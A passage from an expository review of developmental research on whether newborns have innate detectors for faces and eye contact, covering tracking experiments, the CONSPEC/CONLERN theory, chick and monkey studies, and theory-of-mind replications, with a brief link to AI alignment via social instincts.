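# Faces, Gaze, Smiles and Laughter as Innate Cues of Approval

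## What an innate cue of approval would have to detect

Human infants look at faces, respond to eye contact and smile at people within the first months of life, long before they can talk and, on most accounts, before they can work out what anybody else thinks. A pattern in sight, sound or touch is an innate cue if it triggers a reaction in an animal that has not learned the pattern. Faces, direct gaze, smiles and laughter are all candidates. Whether they qualify matters for explaining how people come to want approval, meaning another person's positive feeling towards them because of something they did or are. The question also arises in artificial intelligence research, where Steven Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) proposes reverse-engineering human social instincts as one route to safer machines.

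A four-month-old bats at a hanging toy and makes it ring, and her father, leaning over the cot, looks at her and smiles. His smile is approval only if he is present, he is attending to her, he is pleased, and he is pleased because of what she just did. A photograph of a smiling face fails the first condition because nobody is there. A father who grins at his phone is present and pleased but isn't attending to her. A father who watches her with a blank face, as parents are told to do in the still-face experiment, is attending to her but shows no pleasure. A father who smiles at her because his team has just won meets every condition except the last.

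This four-part breakdown is introduced here for exposition and is not an established taxonomy in developmental psychology. It is useful because a different cue bears on each part: faces on presence, gaze on attention, smiles and laughter on pleasure, and contingency on the cause. Contingency means that one event depends on another, here the father's response on the infant's act. Unlike the other cues, it cannot be found in a single image. A detector would have to compare the timing of the infant's own movements with the timing of changes in her partner, probably over many occasions. Contingency also covers only part of what approval means, because people can feel warmly towards a child for what she is, and then there is no act for the response to depend on.

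### Detecting, orienting and reward

A circuit detects a cue if its activity differs depending on whether the cue is present. An infant orients to the cue if she turns towards it or is slow to look away. The cue rewards her if it makes her more likely to repeat whatever produced it, and it is a primary reward if it does this without ever having been paired with another reward, such as milk or warmth. Writers on infancy often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, but this inference is unsafe. For example, a baby turns her head at a loud bang, but this isn't evidence that the bang rewards her.

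Even orienting has two components. Reynolds and Roth (2018), in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, point out that a bias towards faces may come from a mechanism that makes infants quicker to turn to a face or slower to look away from it.

Some early findings suggest that eye contact affects more than where infants look. *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze* (Beier and Spelke, 2012) reviews research that found that four-week-olds seek eye contact while they nurse and that eye contact strengthens the calming effect of sugar solution. From three months, infants smile at a partner who looks at them and smile less when the partner looks away. But these results don't show infants doing something in order to be looked at, which is the evidence a claim about reward needs.

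### Signs that a response is innate

Nobody can observe innateness directly, so researchers rely on indirect signs. The most familiar is presence at birth, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because newborns tested in a laboratory are usually a day or two old and may already have learned the response. In one study that Reynolds and Roth describe, infants aged 45 hours looked longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's after an average of four hours with her. The infants had learned this preference, since no gene specifies one particular woman's face. An innate response can also be absent at birth, because it may take weeks or years to develop, as the changes of puberty do.

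A cleaner test is whether the response appears without the relevant experience. Experimenters can rear animals under controlled conditions, but they cannot do that with children, and experience starts before birth. Bobwhite quail chicks prefer sounds they heard in the egg, and human newborns prefer their mother's language to a foreign one. Experience with one sense may even shape responses involving another. Newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if they had heard her speak since the birth. Reynolds and Roth suggest that hearing a voice for months in the womb may help prepare an infant to look at the speaker's face, though they call the idea speculative and untested.

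If other species respond to the same pattern, the mechanism is more likely to be inherited, especially if their young grow up very differently from human infants. If the upbringing is similar, as it is for a baby monkey that clings to its mother, shared experience explains the similar response about as well as shared ancestry does.

The remaining test is whether a crude pattern is enough to trigger the response. In the textbook case, goslings fix on a salient object between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and follow it from then on. The object is nearly always their mother, but a boot or a box will do. A gosling that had learned from geese what a goose looks like would be unlikely to accept a box, so Byrnes infers that a simple inborn rule for analysing images picks out the target. But a crude pattern may hold the eye for reasons unrelated to what it resembles, such as strong contrast or a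 layout that suits an immature visual system. The response would then be inborn without being a response to mothers, or to faces, as such. Much of the dispute over newborns and faces is about this possibility.

### What a longer look can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on these cues comes from timing how long infants look at things, a method that Robert Fantz pioneered in the late 1950s. In the basic version, called preferential looking, an infant sees two pictures side by side, and an observer or a camera records how long the infant looks at each. If a group of infants reliably spends more than half of its looking time on one picture, the infants can tell the two apart.

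The effects are often small. In *Infant visual preference for the mother's face*, infants of six and nine months looked at their mother for 30.6 seconds on average and at a stranger for 27.7, a split of roughly 52 to 48. The standard deviations were above ten seconds, so the averages are a poor guide to any one baby. The study found no difference at two weeks or four months.

That null result does not refute the finding with 45-hour-olds, because an infant may distinguish two faces and favour neither. Aslin (2007) makes the general point in *What's in a look?* that a lack of preference does not imply a lack of discrimination. In *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*, for example, five-month-olds showed no preference between moving dots that traced a walking figure and a scrambled version of the same display, although earlier experiments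 with a different method indicate that infants of that age can tell them apart.

Habituation is a different method. The experimenter shows one stimulus repeatedly until the infant's looking time has dropped, typically by half, and then changes it. If she starts looking again, she has noticed the change. This does not always work as planned, because infants sometimes look longer at the familiar item. Hunter and Ames proposed a model in 1988, summarised by Cao and Raz (2022), in which an infant who has only partly taken in a stimulus goes back to it to learn more, while one who has finished with it prefers something new. The model is plausible, but it makes it hard to predict which item an infant will prefer. Kosie (2023), in the plan for a large test of the model, describes the causes of infants' visual preferences as poorly understood.

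It is even harder to tell what an infant feels while she looks. Aslin imagines a politician giving a victory speech, watched by her husband and by a member of the opposing party. Both look at her face for about as long, but her husband feels joy and her opponent is searching for something to use at the next election. Similarly, an infant's long look may reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) concede that the field's tasks rarely separate these. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) describe a related dispute over whether infants stare at an "impossible" event because it violates their expectations or merely because they find the display more attractive. So longer looking at a smiling face than at a neutral one shows that an infant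 can tell them apart, but not that she likes the smile, and still less that she takes it as being about her.

### Theory of mind and when it appears

To understand a smile as being about oneself, in the full adult sense, a person needs theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to other people and predict their behaviour from them. In the standard test of false belief, children hear that a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard and that his mother moves it to another while he is away. They are then asked where he will look for it when he comes back. In the original 1983 study, none of the three-year-olds passed, and correct answers appeared between four and six (described in Zimmer, 2025, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*). A 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues put success below 20% at two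 and a half years and at about 50% roughly a year later, and these findings replicate well.

From 2005, several laboratories claimed that much younger children could succeed at tasks that require no speech. In a 2005 study, a toy moved without a woman seeing it. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the toy in its new place than when she reached where she had left it. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra tested 20 children aged 25 months and reported that most looked at the place where a mistaken person would search before the person searched there.

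The second result has not replicated. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce it with 48 children and then with 78. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, concluded that the procedure does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict anything, and so cannot test what they understand about belief. They added that this leaves open whether infants have a theory of mind.

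The largest attempt to settle the matter is ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between researchers who ran the original studies and researchers whose replications failed. It first tested whether toddlers distinguish a character who knows from one who does not, which is a simpler question than whether they understand false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition the bear saw the move, and in the ignorance condition it was away and saw neither the hiding nor the move. The bear then entered the tunnel, the picture froze, and for four seconds the researchers recorded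 which exit the participants watched.

As predicted, the share of adults' looking that went to the mouse's exit was about 20 percentage points lower when the bear was ignorant. For toddlers it was about 10 points higher, the opposite of what tracking the bear's knowledge should produce. The toddlers had understood the chase, since in the warm-up trials they looked ahead to the exit where the bear would come out. In the full manuscript, which Zimmer includes in her dissertation, the team offers several explanations after the fact. One is that there may have been too much to follow, since toddlers mostly kept their eyes on the moving mouse, while adults glanced back and forth to check what the bear could see. The team says that a negative result from this design could not prove that toddlers are unable to track what the bear knows. *Child Development* was still reviewing the paper in mid-2025.

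There is some evidence on the other side. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) repeated three infant tasks and fully replicated one, which showed that two-year-olds are sensitive to what another person does not know. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) found that toddlers judge characters by their intentions even when a false belief about a toy's location spoils the outcome. That result is somewhat uncertain, because a 37-laboratory project in the ManyBabies series failed to find infants' well-known preference for helpful over unhelpful characters. To reconcile the findings, Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest that infants and toddlers first respond in a practical way to a misinformed person they are dealing with, and cannot step back and judge that person's belief to be wrong until preschool age.

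"Before theory of mind" can therefore safely mean before about age four, if theory of mind means reasoning explicitly about beliefs. It can also refer to the first few months of life, in the stronger sense that no well-replicated experiment shows infants that young representing what another person thinks. Toddlers clearly anticipate what others are trying to do, and one-year-olds show some sensitivity to what a partner has or has not seen, so the phrase should not imply that children are unaware of other minds until they turn four.

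### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose that evolution did equip infants with detectors for faces, gaze and smiles. An eight-year-old reads in a letter that her aunt is proud of her, and feels a glow of pleasure. The letter has no face, eyes or smile, and it arrives weeks after whatever she did. The thought "my aunt is proud of me" set off the feeling, and she had to learn every part of it: who her aunt is, what pride is, how to read. The neurons that carry this thought came to do so during her lifetime, and they would be different in another child, so genes can't specify them in advance. How, then, does an innate reaction attach to a concept that has no innate label?

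This is the symbol grounding problem as Byrnes poses it for social instincts. He argues that saying the child simply learns the connection doesn't solve the problem, because learning needs a signal that marks guesses as right or wrong, and that signal has to come from somewhere. He assumes that the brain builds its concepts from scratch out of experience, and grants that a reader could reject this assumption instead, though he doesn't think that is necessary. If the assumption is correct, hardwired detectors are an obvious candidate for the source of the signal, and in Byrnes's own model, detectors of this general kind help train learned judgements. Smiles the child saw as a baby could then have helped teach her what being approved of is like, years before she could understand approval in a letter.

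## Faces: what newborns prefer and which circuit does it

A baby can learn from a smile only if she is looking at the face. Newborns tend to look at faces from soon after birth. In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu reported, in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, on 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow two scrambled versions of it or a blank. The delivery staff and the experimenters wore partial face masks, so the babies had seen little of any real face.

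Most psychologists ignored this result for more than a decade, partly because it didn't fit what they knew about older infants. Maurer and Barrera (1981), in *Infants' Perception of Natural and Distorted Arrangements of a Schematic Face*, found that two-month-olds looked longer at a drawn face than at a scrambled one but that one-month-olds did not. On its own, that finding suggests that infants learn the preference. But neither gradual learning nor the steady maturing of one brain structure would produce a preference that is present at birth, missing at one month and back at two.

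### The tracking experiments

In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991), Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 newborns, who were 37 minutes old on average. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap inside a large protractor. The experimenter used three white, head-shaped cards: one with a face, one with the same features scrambled, and one blank. She had shuffled the cards and could see only their backs. She held each card about 20 centimetres from the baby's face, waited for the baby to fix on it, and moved it slowly to one side. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21, so the presence of features made a bigger difference than their arrangement.

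In a second experiment, with 41 newborns aged 15 to 69 minutes, the team tested what about the face mattered. They added a card with three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, and another with the same squares upside down. The babies' eyes followed the full face further than the upside-down squares or a face with misplaced features. How far their eyes followed the upright squares did not differ reliably from the results for either the full face or the upside-down squares. Head turns showed no differences. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, still concluded that three blobs were the simplest candidate for what newborns respond to. Later studies with upright and inverted blobs have supported that reasonable guess better than this experiment did.

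The effect has mostly replicated, but with exceptions. In 1983 Maurer and Young found it in eye movements but not in head turns, and only when they scrambled the face severely. A 1999 replication attempt found no preferential tracking, although the newborns could tell the patterns apart in a habituation test.

Morton and Johnson argue that if the babies had learned about faces in the few minutes before the test, their preference should be stronger with age. Among the 41 newborns, the correlation between age and preference was slightly negative (−0.20), though not significantly so. In a later group of 20, tested on their second day, it was −0.50. These results show no sign of learning, but they don't exclude some very rapid learning in the first minutes.

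### Two mechanisms

The gap at one month depended on the test. Maurer and Barrera had shown infants one picture at a time, straight ahead, and timed how long they looked. When Johnson's team used that method, five-week-olds looked at every pattern for about the same time, while ten-week-olds preferred the face. The team then sat infants on an adult's lap in a chair that slowly rotated away from the picture, so the infants had to keep turning to see it. In this test, five-week-olds followed the face further than the other patterns, and ten-week-olds followed them all equally. When the team split the younger group by age, the preference was present at about four weeks and undetectable at about six.

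Each test detected a preference at an age when the other did not. A difference in sensitivity alone would not explain this, because the more sensitive test should have detected a preference at both ages. Morton and Johnson therefore concluded that two separate mechanisms were at work.

They named one of them CONSPEC, after "conspecific", biologists' term for another member of the same species. It contains a rough specification of a face, perhaps no more than three high-contrast blobs in the right places, and it works even if the baby has never seen a face. It turns the baby's eyes towards whatever fits. It seems to operate mainly at the edge of vision, which would explain why the rotating chair revealed it and the straight-ahead picture did not. Newborns cannot follow a moving object smoothly. Their eyes wait until it has drifted about ten degrees to the side and then jump to it, so they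 track it by repeatedly turning towards something in the periphery.

CONLERN is the system that learns what faces look like, and it need not be specialised for faces. In the simplest version of the theory, it has no direct connection with CONSPEC. CONSPEC turns the baby's eyes towards the people around the cot, so a general learning system in the cortex receives many faces and becomes good at processing them. In the second or third month, cortical circuits begin to control where the baby looks and suppress the earlier reflex. By five months, babies no longer prefer a motionless cartoon face, but in another experiment the preference returned when the features moved.

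Morton and Johnson also considered a version in which CONSPEC sends CONLERN an internal signal to learn whenever a face-like pattern is present, and they could not rule it out for human infants. The difference matters if innate detectors are supposed to help ground a concept such as approval. In the simple version, the detector selects the learning system's input but provides no information about what that input is. If the detector also sends a signal, that signal could serve as a label, which is closer to what Byrnes's account requires.

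### What the theory owes to chicks

The theory began with research on imprinting. Newly hatched chicks will attach to almost any conspicuous moving object larger than a matchbox, yet in nature they attach to a hen. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) describes how Gabriel Horn and his collaborators worked out why. When they damaged a small region of the chick's forebrain, now called the IMM, chicks trained on a rotating red box lost most of their preference for it, while chicks trained on a stuffed hen lost little of theirs. Something outside the IMM was evidently still drawing the second group to the hen.

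Johnson and Horn then reared chicks in the dark and offered them a stuffed hen alongside objects made by cutting up and jumbling a hen's pelt. The chicks favoured the head and neck, as long as the parts were properly arranged. The heads of other bird species attracted them just as strongly. So the inborn preference isn't specific to hens, but it still leads the chick to its mother because she is normally the nearest thing with a head. The chick then uses the IMM to learn what she in particular looks like.

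The preference is innate in the sense that chicks need no visual experience to develop it, but they do need to move about at some point between 12 and 36 hours after hatching. Chicks will also learn to tread on a pedal for a view of an attractive object, even without a working IMM, so seeing certain things is a reward for them in the strict sense. The newborn tracking experiments show only that babies turn towards faces. Showing that faces reward babies too would take separate evidence.

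### Visibility and top-heaviness

The main objection to CONSPEC is that babies might like face-like patterns for reasons unrelated to faces. One version appeals to what newborns can see. Any picture can be rebuilt by adding together striped patterns of various widths. The amplitude spectrum gives the strength of each set of stripes, and the phase spectrum gives their positions, which largely determine what the picture looks like. Newborns are most sensitive to broad stripes, between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per degree of visual angle, and see almost nothing finer than two cycles per degree. On the "linear systems model", as Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) describe it, only the amplitude spectrum influences a newborn's preferences. A face would then be attractive because it happens to have strong contrast at the stripe widths newborns see best.

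Kleiner tested this in 1987 on 48 babies with an average age of 1.7 days. She made two hybrids from a drawn face and a lattice, each combining the amplitudes of one with the phases of the other. Much of what she found favours the visibility account. Babies preferred the hybrid with the face's amplitudes to the one with the face's phases, although phase carries the arrangement of the features. But the model also implies that they should have no preference between the original drawing and the hybrid with the same amplitudes, and they looked at the drawing 69% of the time. Unlike Kleiner, Morton and Johnson concluded that newborns know something about faces, and on this comparison their reading seems better. Visibility still matters a great deal. Newborns oriented far more to a checkerboard designed to suit their eyes than to the standard drawn face, so they do not prefer faces to everything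 else.

A more serious rival account comes from Francesca Simion's laboratory in Padua. In *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, Simion and Di Giorgio (2015) propose that newborns have several general biases that faces happen to satisfy. The best known is a preference for top-heavy patterns, which have more elements in the upper half. Another is a preference for "congruent" patterns, which have more elements at their wider end, as a face has two eyes in its wider upper part and only a mouth near the narrower chin. Newborns showed both preferences with geometric shapes that look nothing like faces. They also preferred three blobs scattered in the upper half of an outline to three blobs arranged as a face, and they preferred a photograph of a face with its features rearranged towards the top to one of the same face intact. It is hard to see why they would prefer the rearranged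 face if CONSPEC is a template for faces.

The strongest evidence that newborns have a face detector, and not just a preference for patterns with more elements in the upper half, comes from changing the contrast. Farroni and colleagues showed newborns upright and inverted faces, both drawn and photographed, in normal and reversed contrast. The babies preferred the upright face when the features were dark on a light background, but not when they were light on dark. A rule that only counted elements in the upper half should produce the same preference in either contrast, whereas a face detector should need dark features, because light normally comes from above and leaves the eyes and mouth in shadow. A dark pupil against the white of the eye has the same polarity, which may also matter at close range.

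Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the reversed condition produced a null result, and that reversing the contrast may have made the patterns harder to tell apart. They reasonably ask for the same manipulation to be tested with non-face patterns. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, are more skeptical of the general-bias account. They point out that neither chicks nor the brain responses of human newborns show a general preference for top-heavy patterns, and that contrast polarity, vertical symmetry and the shape of the head outline also affect newborns' responses. If the general-bias account needed a separate sensory filter for each of these properties, it would lose much of its advantage in simplicity over a face detector.

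The dispute remains open, but both sides agree that either mechanism would pick out faces well enough in a baby's everyday surroundings. They disagree about what else would trigger the mechanism and whether natural selection shaped it for faces in particular. Reynolds and Roth report that by three months infants no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns, though they still prefer faces. Simion and Di Giorgio agree that experience has changed the preference by that age.

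### Evidence from the brain

Morton and Johnson suggested that CONSPEC depends on structures below the cortex, such as the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives input from the eyes and directs gaze. They thought so largely because the pathway from the eye to the colliculus matures earlier than the one to visual cortex.

A more direct test uses the fact that the outer, or temporal, half of each eye's view contributes relatively more to the subcortical route, and the inner, or nasal, half contributes more to the cortical one. Researchers patched one eye of each newborn and showed patterns to the other. The babies preferred the face-like pattern only when it appeared in the temporal half. Johnson and colleagues report that adults, too, turn faster to face-like patterns in the temporal half. In another experiment, this adult advantage disappeared when the faces were in colours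 the colliculus doesn't respond to. These results support a subcortical route, but they don't show that it contains a face template. Simion and Di Giorgio also give the colliculus a leading role, as the source of newborns' better sensitivity in the upper visual field.

Recordings from single neurons in monkeys suggest but do not prove that a subcortical circuit produces newborns' preference for faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara review a 2020 study that found neurons in the colliculus that responded quickly, and more strongly to face-like patterns than to scrambled ones. An earlier study had found similar neurons in the pulvinar, a relay connected to both the colliculus and the cortex. But the neurons in both places responded equally to upright and inverted patterns. Newborn babies treat the two differently, so neurons like these could not produce the babies' preference on their own. The fast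 response in the colliculus also need not have bypassed the cortex, because the colliculus receives input from visual cortex as well as from the eye. To find out whether it did, an experimenter has to block the cortical route and see whether the response survives.

The best evidence for inborn face-responsive neurons comes from chicks. Kobylkov, Vallortigara and their co-workers recorded from young chicks that had never seen a face, and found neurons that responded strongly to a schematic face and much less to inverted or asymmetric versions. This is close to what Morton and Johnson proposed, except that the neurons were in the caudolateral nidopallium, a higher associative area of the forebrain, and not in the chick's equivalent of the colliculus. The neurons' responses to faces and other patterns differed soon after the picture appeared, so the team suspects that an earlier, subcortical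 stage detects the face and passes the result on, but they have not located that stage.

In *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns* (2019), Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old while face-like patterns slowly appeared and faded at a fixed rhythm. Brain activity at that rhythm was stronger for upright patterns than for inverted ones. They traced this response to cortical areas, mainly on the right, that overlap with the adult face network, and concluded that a cortical route specialised for faces already works at birth. That would challenge the original theory, in which the cortex has little influence on face preference until the second month. But scalp recordings locate activity only roughly, and the cortex could be responding to a signal that began below it. A selective response in the cortex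 also wouldn't show that the cortex controls where the baby looks.

Experience may also affect how newborns respond to faces from the first day. *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth* describes newborns whose cortex responded to a moving face but not to a moving arm. The response to the face was stronger in babies who were more hours old. Brief contact with parents may therefore have contributed to it, and could also have contributed to other results from babies several days old.

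The National Eye Institute's *Earliest look at newborns' visual cortex reveals the minds babies are born with* (2020) described the brain of a baby as young as six days as apparently "hardwired" for seeing faces. The brain scans behind that announcement measured connections. Regions that later respond to faces were already linked more strongly to the part of visual cortex that handles central vision than to the part that handles peripheral vision. The researchers concluded that such connections come before specialised function, which is a weaker claim than the announcement's.

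Clear evidence that the cortex responds selectively to faces starts at about two months. One research group scanned infants aged two to nine months and found several areas that responded more to faces than to other things. Those infants saw only a small set of film clips, so *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the response would hold up with many different images shown briefly. The researchers showed 46 infants aged two to six months six photographs per second, with a face as every sixth picture. A brain response at exactly once per second would mean that the infant's brain was distinguishing faces from the other pictures. Infants under four months showed no such response to the photographs used in earlier studies, but they did when the researchers switched to brighter pictures with larger subjects and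 smoother backgrounds. An earlier null result with three- to four-month-olds may therefore have occurred because the pictures were too small for the infants to see well. But two-month-olds have already had weeks of practice with faces, so the finding provides little evidence about what was there at birth.

### Raising monkeys without faces

To separate practice from inheritance, researchers have raised monkeys that never saw a face. The two best-known studies seem to contradict each other.

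In Sugita's study (2008), macaques reared without faces still preferred faces to objects when they first saw them. They did not prefer monkey faces to human ones, as would be expected if the detector is crude. Sugita then showed some of them only human faces for a month, and they became far better at telling human faces apart than monkey faces. Those that saw monkey faces instead became better at telling monkey faces apart. Johnson and colleagues think these results reflect the two processes in their theory, a broad initial preference and experience that narrows what the cortex learns.

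Arcaro and colleagues (2017) scanned juvenile monkeys that had grown up without seeing faces and found that they lacked the patches of face-selective cortex that other monkeys have. The monkeys also showed no interest in faces, and the researchers took both results as evidence against an innate preference. In later work, Arcaro and Livingstone proposed that monkeys are instead born with a general map of the visual field. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces fall on the part of the map that handles central vision, and that part gradually specialises in them.

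The missing patches are compatible with an innate detector. Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that the detector might be below the cortex or consist of scattered neurons that a scanner would miss. On the two-process theory, face-selective cortex should not develop in an animal that has had no faces to learn from. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also note that the normally reared monkeys in Arcaro's study were drawn to faces before their patches appeared, so something other than the patches must have attracted them.

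The deprived monkeys' behaviour is harder to explain, because if the preference for faces is innate, they should have looked at faces, as Sugita's monkeys did. Kobylkov and Vallortigara plausibly suggest that long deprivation may have disrupted normal development, but Sugita's monkeys were also deprived and kept their preference, so deprivation alone does not explain the difference. The monkey studies so far give good evidence that face-selective cortex needs experience, but conflicting evidence about whether a preference for faces survives without it.

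The chick results are such important evidence partly because researchers can test a chick before it has seen any face, which they can rarely do with a newborn baby, as Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. Researchers also don't have to deprive the chick of faces for months. But chicks are only distantly related to humans, and a similar preference in both does not establish that the mechanism is the same.

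In 2017 Reid and colleagues reported that human fetuses, which have not seen a face, already respond preferentially to face-like patterns. If that is right, experience of faces after birth cannot explain the preference. But the light has to pass through the mother's body, so it is difficult to know what the fetus sees. The case for an inborn preference is reasonably strong without this result and should not rely on it.

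### What the detector supplies

Human newborns probably have an inborn bias to turn their eyes towards faces, and subcortical structures probably play a large part in it. It is less certain whether evolution shaped this bias to detect faces or whether faces merely benefit from more general biases. Either way, the bias provides only rough evidence that a person is there, since a piece of card with a few marks on it can also attract a newborn's gaze, and the same arrangement can make adults see faces in clouds.

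Newborns' preference for face-like patterns provides no evidence about approval. Three dark blobs have no expression, and a mechanism that needs only the blobs would respond to both a delighted parent and a furious one. Morton and Johnson said that newborns need not know what a face means. There is some evidence that the subcortical route in adults responds to fearful faces. Some people with damage to visual cortex can guess, better than chance, the expression on a face shown in the blind part of their visual field. Critics dispute that this route is responsible, and even if it is, a sensitivity to fear would help detect danger, not approval.

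The bias can give a baby chances to learn because it keeps drawing her gaze back to where smiles appear. Johnson and colleagues suggest that when a face is close, the same mechanism may draw her attention to the eyes.

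## Eye contact: detecting that someone is attending to you

A face in front of a baby shows that somebody is there, but that person may be attending to something else. People usually look at what they are attending to, so someone looking at the baby is probably attending to her. But a father may look at his daughter while thinking about work, or listen closely to her with his back turned.

Human gaze direction is easy to read because the iris stands out against the white of the eye, or sclera. Johnson and colleagues mention a proposal that humans lost the dark pigment in the sclera as an adaptation for signalling where they are looking. *Premises of social cognition* (Guellaï, Hausberger and colleagues, 2020) lists other species that respond to gaze, including jackdaws, horses, capuchin monkeys, infant chimpanzees and dogs. Dogs obey less when the person giving the command isn't looking at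 them. This range of species suggests that sensitivity to gaze is evolutionarily old, although dogs that live with people have many chances to learn what human gaze means.

### The newborn experiments

Farroni, Csibra and colleagues (2002), in *Eye contact detection in humans from birth*, showed 17 newborns two photographs of a face side by side, one with the eyes looking straight ahead and the other with the eyes looking to the side. The babies looked at the face with direct gaze for 106.8 seconds on average and at the other for 63.7 seconds. They also turned towards the direct gaze more often, 17.8 times on average against 12.7. The looking times split about 63 to 37, a much bigger difference than the one between mothers and strangers in the study of six- and nine-month-olds.

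Despite the title, the babies were two to five days old. By then each had probably seen several faces at close range, most of them looking straight at her. If newborns can learn their mother's face within hours, they might also learn within a few days that faces usually have centred eyes, a possibility the experiment can't rule out.

*Factors influencing newborns’ preference for faces with eye contact* (Farroni, 2006) again found that newborns prefer faces with direct gaze. The preference disappeared when the face was upside down or the head was turned.

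Replications by other teams are scarce, and the related results are mixed. In *Difference in Visual Social Predispositions Between Newborns at Low- and High-risk*, Di Giorgio, Frasnelli and colleagues (2016) showed a pair of faces, one with direct gaze and one with averted gaze, to babies with and without an autistic older sibling. The two groups did not differ significantly on this task, but that doesn't show whether either group preferred direct gaze. In *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*, which used the same task, four-month-olds without an autistic sibling showed no preference for direct gaze.

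The result at four months need not contradict the newborn finding, because whether newborns prefer faces also depends on age and method. Four-month-olds can evidently still tell the two kinds of gaze apart. In their second experiment, Farroni's team recorded electrical activity from these infants' scalps and found a stronger response to faces with direct gaze. According to *Speech Intonation Induces Enhanced Face Perception in Infants*, the difference was in the N290, an early brain response to faces, and turning the face upside down disrupts the effect.

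### A gaze detector or a better match to a face

In his 1995 book *Mindblindness*, the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen proposed that infants have an innate "eye-direction detector" that finds eyes, works out whether they point at the infant or elsewhere, and treats a creature whose eyes point at something as seeing that thing. The last step would give a baby a minimal idea of another mind. Newborns look longer at a face with open eyes than at one with closed eyes, which fits the proposal but is evidence only for the first step, finding eyes.

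Farroni's team has a simpler explanation. If newborns have a rough template of a face, with dark blobs where the eyes should be, a face with direct gaze fits it better because each dark iris sits in the middle of the white. When the eyes turn sideways, the irises move off-centre and the pattern loses its symmetry. The difference could be noticeable at arm's length or closer, where the eyes take up a good part of the baby's view. The baby would then prefer direct gaze without registering that anyone was looking at her.

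The 2006 results favour this explanation. A woman with her head turned can still look at a baby out of the corner of her eye. A detector that computed gaze direction should register this, but a template for a frontal face would miss it. Defenders of the detector could fairly answer that newborns see poorly and that an inborn detector might handle only the easiest case, but the two proposals would then be very hard to tell apart in newborns.

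Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005) suggested in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli* that newborns may need dark features on a light face because they are looking for eye contact. If so, some of the evidence for a face detector could be evidence for an eye detector.

Guellaï and her co-workers tried to separate the effect of direct gaze from that of symmetry. They showed 32 newborns, aged 47 hours on average, a 75-second video of a woman talking to them. For half the babies she looked into the camera, and for the other half she looked slightly above it, as if at something far behind the baby. In both versions the white of the eye showed equally on the left and right of the iris, so a template that only registered left-right symmetry should respond equally to both. But babies in the direct-gaze group watched for 58.6 seconds on average, compared with 33.1 seconds in the other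 group.

This is the best evidence that newborns detect more than a symmetrical pair of eyes, but it has weaknesses. The team reported how much white showed on either side of the iris but not above or below it, where looking upward changes the eye's appearance most. Each woman also recorded her speech separately for the two versions, and she may have been livelier when she looked into the camera. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small shift of the eyes. The babies could probably see the shift, since each eye spanned about six degrees of their view. I would still want another laboratory to repeat the result before relying on it heavily.

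### What eye contact may do in the brain

Atsushi Senju and Mark Johnson's "fast-track modulator" model concerns what happens after the brain detects direct gaze, so it is compatible with either account of the trigger. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, the subcortical route that orients newborns to faces also quickly and crudely detects direct gaze. It then changes how the cortex processes the face, including in areas that deal with identity, movement and other people's intentions. The prefrontal cortex adds information about the task and the social situation, so the same look can have different effects in different circumstances.

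In this model, unlike the simple version of the two-process theory, the inborn mechanism sends the cortex a signal, which could label the moments when somebody is looking. Johnson and colleagues suggest that such signals may also partly determine which cortical areas come to specialise in social information.

Most of the evidence comes from adults. In one experiment, researchers showed a face to one of each participant's eyes and flashed bright patterns at the other, which delays awareness of the face. Participants became aware of the face sooner when its gaze was direct than when it was averted. In another experiment, a patient whose visual cortex no longer worked had a stronger response to direct than to averted gaze in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and is part of the proposed route. Eye contact also affected activity in the prefrontal cortex within 150 to 170 milliseconds,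 before it affected the superior temporal sulcus, an area that analyses gaze direction in more detail.

These findings make a fast response to eye contact plausible, but adults have had decades of practice, so the findings are little evidence of what babies are born with. The timing also doesn't rule out the cortex, because visual signals can reach it well within 150 milliseconds. In recordings from the monkey pulvinar, a few neurons responded to face-like patterns in under 50 milliseconds, which is probably too fast for the cortex to have contributed. Other neurons, which were sensitive to faces and gaze, took significantly longer. The fast route may therefore signal that a face is present before it carries any information about where the eyes point.

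### Remembering a face and following a gaze

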